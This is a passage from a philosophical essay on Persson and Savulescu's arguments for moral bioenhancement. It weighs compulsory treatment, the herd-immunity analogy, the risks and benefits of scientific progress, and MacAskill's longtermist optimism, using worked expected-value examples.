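The philosopher Vojin Rakić objects that compulsory treatment would deprive people of their freedom and so would itself be a form of ultimate harm. On Persson and Savulescu's definition, this would be true only if lives without that freedom were not worth living, which is hard to believe. They reply that nobody has ever had unlimited freedom and that some restrictions on it are beneficial. A person can accept this and still think that compulsory treatment of the whole world would need far better evidence than anyone has.

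Persson and Savulescu have since become more cautious. In 2017 they argued mainly for research, and admitted that moral bioenhancement might be misused, would not be enough by itself and might never become safe and effective. But they did not rule out imposing it without consent, particularly on children, whom parents already shape without asking them. Their more cautious position leaves their original problem unsolved, because a voluntary programme will still tend to miss the people who most need it.

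Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, tries to solve this problem by comparing immoral behaviour to an infectious disease. Vaccinating enough people also protects the unvaccinated, because the infection reaches too few new hosts to keep spreading. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, immunising more than three quarters of the population brings the average number of new infections per case below one, and the outbreak shrinks. Gibson thinks behaviour can spread in a similar way, and cites a study in which rudeness passed from one person to another and then to others who had never met the first. If enough people volunteered for moral bioenhancement, he argues, the rest would meet fewer bad examples and more good ones, and would behave better without being treated themselves.

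This might work against rudeness or corruption, but herd immunity stops an outbreak from growing without preventing every case. A single case of measles does little harm in a well-vaccinated city, but a single person might be enough to end the world. People who want to destroy humanity have also remained extremely rare, so each of them presumably already inspires fewer than one other on average. If the average were one half, every person who reached the idea alone would lead to one more in the long run (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). Stopping all imitation would then halve the number of would-be destroyers, and those who reached the idea alone would remain. Gibson concedes that his proposal would not directly stop small groups or individuals, and leaves them to the police and counterterrorism services, but they are the reason Persson and Savulescu wanted compulsion.

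The distribution of the danger also matters. The 1% yearly risk could come from a million people with one chance in 100 million each, or from ten people with one chance in 1,000 each. If 90% of the population took a perfectly effective treatment, the risk would fall by 90% if everybody were equally dangerous, but it would not fall at all if it came from ten people who all refused.

*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that enhancement might even make some people more dangerous. Someone who wants to end all life out of pity, for example, might become more determined if a drug strengthened his compassion. Persson and Savulescu insist that moral reasoning must guide sympathy, but a drug that increased sympathy would not supply that reasoning. The article concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

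The only remedy in Persson and Savulescu's writings that would reach everybody is the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors every mind and intervenes whenever someone is about to commit murder, torture or another grave wrong. They do not expect anyone to build it, but use it to ask whether losing the ability to do terrible things would be so bad. Bostrom's general solution, surveillance of everyone in real time, would leave people's minds alone but would have to monitor almost as much.

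A less drastic remedy would start with the people who have the means. In the example, they are one million of eight billion people, or one in 8,000. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, licences for amateurs, and limiting the most sensitive services to a few closely supervised providers. Such measures could work without making everyone good or identifying who is malicious, provided that they keep the dangerous materials and equipment in few hands. He regards them as only partial protection, and they would fail if anyone could make the weapon from ordinary household items.

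## Scientific progress and the long-term future

It is hard to restrict dangerous materials to a few people if scientists keep finding easier ways to make weapons, so Persson and Savulescu asked whether scientific progress is worth its risks. In 2008 they compared it to a lottery in which, as Fenton reports the example, a player has a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. Anyone who entered would be "almost crazy". They thought progress was similar because it will almost certainly improve an already high quality of life a little, but slightly raises the risk that people will soon die through its misuse.

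On these figures, the verdict on the lottery agrees with standard decision theory, although Fenton describes it as contrary to it. That theory recommends the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the player owns £100,000 and could win £1,000, the expected loss is £1,000 and the expected gain is £20, so the theory recommends refusing even if the player has no special dread of ruin.

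The comparison with science is also loose, because the player will probably win nothing, while scientific progress is almost certain to bring some benefit. If the player had a 99% chance of winning the £1,000, the expected gain would be £990 and the bet would be nearly fair, so a slightly bigger prize would make it worth taking.

Gunson and McLachlan (2013), in *Risk, Russian-roulette and lotteries*, object that the analogy distorts the issue and that Persson and Savulescu conflate risk with uncertainty. A lottery involves risk in the technical sense because the player knows the odds, but nobody knows the odds that a discovery will help someone end the world. Gunson and McLachlan also argue that the benefits of cognitive enhancement alone would outweigh the case for tying it to moral enhancement. But their own point about uncertainty makes it harder for either side to be confident about the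 balance.

### What progress could gain or prevent

Fenton mainly objects that Persson and Savulescu underestimate the benefits of scientific progress. Many people live with disease, disability, crop failure or a worsening climate, and science could improve their lives enormously. She adds, following Allen Buchanan, that even well-off people may need further advances to stay that way. Some enhancements also become more valuable to each person as others get them, so it is a mistake to treat the benefits as private and only the risks as public.

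She also argues that holding back science could be fatal. If climate change has gone too far for existing remedies, cleverer scientists might still find a way to reverse it. And moral bioenhancement needs "significant scientific advances", as Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2008, so a society that slowed science down for safety would also delay that remedy.

Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that their argument relies on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, not on undervaluing the benefits. This directly answers the complaint about the size of the benefits, but it doesn't answer Fenton's other points. Someone who gives catastrophe special weight also has a special reason to want any science that might prevent one.

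Gordon and Ragonese also start from the worry about the remedy in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They describe a "spinning wheel of delays", in which people hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, which delays moral enhancement too. They propose giving new forms of cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement, under regulation. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first.

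This would limit how many people had enhanced minds, but not how many could use their discoveries. Persson and Savulescu mention Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse. The scientists' study then appeared on the internet. Research into making people kinder could also accidentally produce something harmful, such as a drug that makes them easier to exploit.

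### Worse in one respect, or worse overall

In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, the last chapter of their book, Persson and Savulescu (2012) go further than their 2008 conclusion that progress is for the worse in one respect. They suggest that having modern technology became worse *all things considered* about half a century earlier, when it first supplied the means of ultimate harm. This judgement holds only while people cannot handle those means responsibly. It does not cover all technology since the Stone Age, although they think even that claim is less absurd than it sounds, because the average quality of life may not have risen much since then.

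Their main evidence is a comparison with natural dangers. They cite estimates that an asteroid able to kill a billion people strikes about twice in a million years, and that a volcanic super-eruption happens about once in 50,000 years. The chance per century is therefore about 0.02% for the asteroid and 0.2% for the eruption. Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the present century at no better than 50%. Even if he overstated the danger a hundredfold, the risk would still be at least 0.5%, more than twice the two natural risks combined.

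Rees's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody can check it against a record of past centuries, as they can with estimates for eruptions. Still, technology has quite plausibly raised the total risk of catastrophe. To show that technology has made things worse overall, Persson and Savulescu would also have to weigh that extra risk against the lives technology has saved and improved. They rightly point out that if modern technology soon ended life that would otherwise have lasted for millennia, the final verdict on it would have to be negative. But that verdict assumes the catastrophe has already happened. People who do not know whether it will happen have to consider how likely it is.

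The stronger claim also doesn't imply that research should stop. It might have been better if nobody had built a nuclear weapon, but closing the laboratories now would not remove the weapons. Persson and Savulescu agree that research should continue. They say that without further science humanity might be unable to deal with other dangers, such as asteroids, and that billions of people need advanced technology to live decently without exhausting the planet. They would redirect research, with much less of it going to weapons and to extending the human lifespan beyond about 120 years. They would also restrict the publication of studies that could help terrorists.

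### The cost of delay

Harris thinks that people would die as a result of waiting for moral enhancement. Every day some people die of causes that faster research might have prevented, and nobody knows how long the wait would be. He borrows a phrase from the social historian Barrington Moore Jr, who held that anyone who condemns the violence of a revolution must also count "the violence of normal times". Harris finds it ironic that Savulescu, who had opposed delays to medical innovation, was now arguing for one.

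How much this matters depends on what the delay achieves. Suppose, with invented figures, that slower research postpones by ten years a treatment that would save a million lives a year. Ten million people would die as a result. If the delay also lowers by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it saves eight million lives on average, and the comparison narrowly favors Harris's position. But if we also count the people who would never be born after such a catastrophe, the delay could easily be justified.

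Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended waiting. They regard moral bioenhancement as urgent, so delaying the science that might produce it would make little sense for them. They would rather use cognitive enhancement to speed up research, including research into moral bioenhancement.

The 2008 article is less clear. Carter and Gordon quote a passage in which Persson and Savulescu find sufficient reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". Harris calls Persson and Savulescu's claim to have left the overall balance open "disingenuous", because they also said that cognitive enhancement would have to come with a moral enhancement that reached everyone. But according to Carter and Gordon, Persson and Savulescu also made a weaker demand, that *research* into moral enhancement should accompany cognitive enhancement, which fits the later denial much better.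 By 2024 Persson and Savulescu thought that cognitive enhancement might even be necessary, to help people predict the consequences of their actions.

### A break-even case

An invented example shows how large the benefits of progress would have to be. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if science stops. If science continues, there is a 1% chance of losing everything and a 99% chance of a better future. By expected value alone, continuing is worthwhile only if the better future is worth more than 100 ÷ 0.99, or about 101.01 units, which is an improvement of about 1.01%.

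Science could surely make life 1% better, which seems to favour Fenton, but the improvement has to apply to the whole future. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 equally good years ahead, a benefit that lasted only one century would have to roughly double the value of that century. A permanent benefit, such as the eradication of a disease, is much more likely to be large enough. Each repeated gamble also requires a further improvement. After 100 gambles, the chance that humanity had survived would be only 37%, and the future would have to be about 2.7 times as good to compensate.

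Suppose that stopping is also risky, because science would have removed some existing danger. One simple way to give catastrophe special weight is to multiply the badness of losing everything by ten. The table shows how large an improvement would make continuing just worthwhile.

| Risk of losing everything if science stops | Risk if science continues | Improvement needed by expected value alone | Improvement needed if the loss counts tenfold |
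| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | 1.01% | 10.1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.51% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 1% | −1.01% | −10.1% |

In the last row, science removes more risk than it adds. Continuing it would be worthwhile even if it made the future about 1% worse, or 10% worse if the special weight is applied. The special weight favours whichever course is safer, so it supports caution about science only if science adds more risk than it removes.

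Persson and Savulescu's example of geoengineering shows how hard it is to judge whether a technology will do more good than harm. Spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but it might also disrupt the monsoons on which billions of people depend for food. If carbon dioxide kept building up in the meantime, stopping the spraying would cause a devastating jump in temperature. They still want scientists to study such schemes carefully, because humanity may become desperate enough to use them.

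Whether catastrophe deserves special weight is also debatable. Buchak, in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximising gambles can be rational and beneficial*, says that recent decision theory casts doubt on whether rational people always prefer the choice with the highest expected utility. This could help Persson and Savulescu justify giving catastrophe extra weight. But she uses the point to explain why people might reasonably volunteer for HIV studies in which the medical risks seem to outweigh the benefits. If rational people may depart from expected utility, they may take a gamble as well as refuse one.

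Persson and Savulescu may not need the special weight anyway. Wilkinson notes in *In defence of fanaticism* that when enough is at stake, even a tiny probability can determine which option has the highest expected value. If success could lead to enough blissful lives, donating to speculative research can have the highest expected value even with one chance in 10^100 of success, which many people find hard to accept. In 2017 Persson and Savulescu called the disvalue of ultimate harm "indefinitely high", because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of worthwhile lives. If so, hardly any benefit to the present generation could justify even a minute increase in the risk. By the same reasoning, almost any sacrifice would be justified for a minute reduction, including paying for research that might prevent a catastrophe.

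### MacAskill's case for optimism

All these calculations assume that the future is worth having. William MacAskill defends that assumption in *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He is optimistic mainly because people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities have typically been a means to some other end or a side effect of pursuing it, and even sadists may partly want power or status.

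If this is right, some people will work towards the best possible future, which MacAskill calls "eutopia", and almost nobody will work towards the worst, "anti-eutopia". A tyrant who makes people miserable to get rich will presumably cause much less misery than one whose only aim is misery. Technology could strengthen the argument. A factory owner who pollutes a river does not want the pollution, and will switch to a clean process once it costs no more. As people get better at achieving their aims, they may find ways to avoid the harms nobody wanted while still producing the good things they want.

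MacAskill thinks the risk of a great-power war in the next hundred years is unacceptably high, and that engineered diseases could threaten human survival.

Persson and Savulescu accept that people's motives are asymmetrical in this way. They object that we can learn little about the futures in between by comparing the two extremes, and that a fairly bad future could be the likeliest of all. Suppose that eutopia has a 2% chance and is worth 100, a moderately good future has a 38% chance and is worth 5, a moderately bad one has a 60% chance and is worth −10, and anti-eutopia is too unlikely to matter. The expected value is 2 + 1.9 − 6, or −2.1, even though eutopia is far likelier than anti-eutopia.

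MacAskill could answer that eutopia would be vastly better than any ordinary future. If it were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the expected value would be about +16. He says only that his argument gives "some reason" to think the future's expected value is positive, and the objection does not refute that claim.

### Harm that nobody wants

Persson and Savulescu reply mainly that people can bring about a terrible future without aiming at one. For example, a government might use nuclear weapons to gain power. Accidents and unforeseen effects are also more likely to damage a working system than to improve it. Effects are especially hard to predict when they come from advanced technology or from the combined actions of billions of people.

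Partiality makes this worse, because people will accept a large harm to strangers or later generations in return for a small benefit to themselves or people close to them. They are also prone to wishful thinking about how likely the harm is. A factory owner may therefore go on polluting if a clean process costs a little more and the people downstream are strangers.

This is a good reason to doubt that unwanted harms will disappear. But people have always been partial and made mistakes, and Persson and Savulescu, like MacAskill, assume that most people today have lives worth living. If so, past generations must have preserved or repaired a great deal. Persson and Savulescu could reply that earlier mistakes were local, while a nuclear war might leave nobody able to repair anything.

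That reply gives more reason to expect a short future, but not a long and miserable one. If humanity died out painlessly, the future after that would have no value, which is better than negative value. MacAskill finds it hard to see how enormous numbers of people spread across the cosmos could end up miserable. Persson and Savulescu answer that mistakes and side effects could produce such a future. But those people would also need food, air and working machines, so the mistakes that can destroy a happy civilisation could also destroy a miserable one. Persson and Savulescu think a good world is harder to maintain, since people must work constantly to live well but can live badly without doing anything. They are right up to a point, though even people who live badly must do some work to avoid starving.

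Persson and Savulescu's stronger argument for pessimism is that suffering can be more intense than happiness, so a miserable period could outweigh a longer happy one. Nobody would agree to the worst tortures in exchange for the greatest pleasures. Hope cannot be as intense as terror, and joy cannot match chronic depression. Anger can grow into fury, while gratitude cannot become as intense, and this also makes excessive revenge more likely. MacAskill concedes that the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good, and that this "gives grounds for pessimism". This difference in intensity does not show that the average life will be bad, since that also depends on how common the worst experiences are and how long they last.

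Persson and Savulescu also argue that good things, once lost, often cannot be recovered. They quote MacAskill's own remark that people can change their minds later if they preserve something, but can never get it back if they let it be destroyed. They accept, however, that removing something bad can also be permanent, and the eradication of smallpox may turn out to be an example.

After a collapse, survivors might fight over scarce resources and undo whatever they had rebuilt. MacAskill thinks civilisation might recover from a major setback under certain conditions, for instance if fossil fuels were still easy to reach. Persson and Savulescu reply that the recovery might be too weak or too brief to make up for the suffering before it.

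MacAskill also discusses "value lock-in", in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. If concern for future generations became locked in, the outlook would be much better. Persson and Savulescu doubt this will happen, because people find it hard to care about those they will never meet, and even MacAskill took a long time to accept longtermism. Locking in values is also dangerous, since a society that had done so in the eighteenth century would still have slavery. A society could try to lock in tolerance instead, so that its other values can improve, but intolerant groups might grow and take over.

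### If the future is worse than nothing

Persson and Savulescu's pessimism may undermine their own reason for fearing ultimate harm. They say the long-run future may well be worse on average than non-existence. If its expected value were worse than that of non-existence, a painless end to humanity would be better than humanity continuing, and would be a benefit rather than a harm by their comparative definition.

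They partly accept this, because they would rather humanity ended painlessly than lived through certain catastrophes. They think animal suffering probably strengthens the case. They also say that painlessly ending all sentient life in a hellish world might do a great deal of good. But they set this aside as irrelevant to longtermism, because longtermists hope for a future that is better than non-existence.

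This reply defines the problem away, since whether to hope for such a future depends partly on how likely it is. Persson and Savulescu give a better answer when they suggest that people could avoid catastrophe by less drastic means, including moral enhancement. Suppose that the future is worth −10 if people stay as they are and +50 if they improve enough. Continuing then has a positive expected value if the chance of sufficient improvement is more than one in six. Persson and Savulescu do not estimate that chance. In 2012 they called sufficient improvement "a definite possibility" and declined to predict whether a happy ending was more likely than a catastrophe.

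MacAskill's remark about preservation gives Persson and Savulescu another reason to keep humanity going. As long as people exist, they can learn more about where the future is heading and try to change it, whereas extinction would be final. This reason would be weaker if a tyranny could lock in its values and prevent anyone from changing course.

The word "painlessly" also matters. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would kill people in agony and cut short many worthwhile lives, so it would do great harm even if the distant future would have been bad. It might also leave survivors in the sort of misery it was supposed to prevent. Many people would add that killing someone who wants to live violates that person's rights, whatever the future holds. Persson and Savulescu cannot easily make this objection, because they are sceptical about moral rights.
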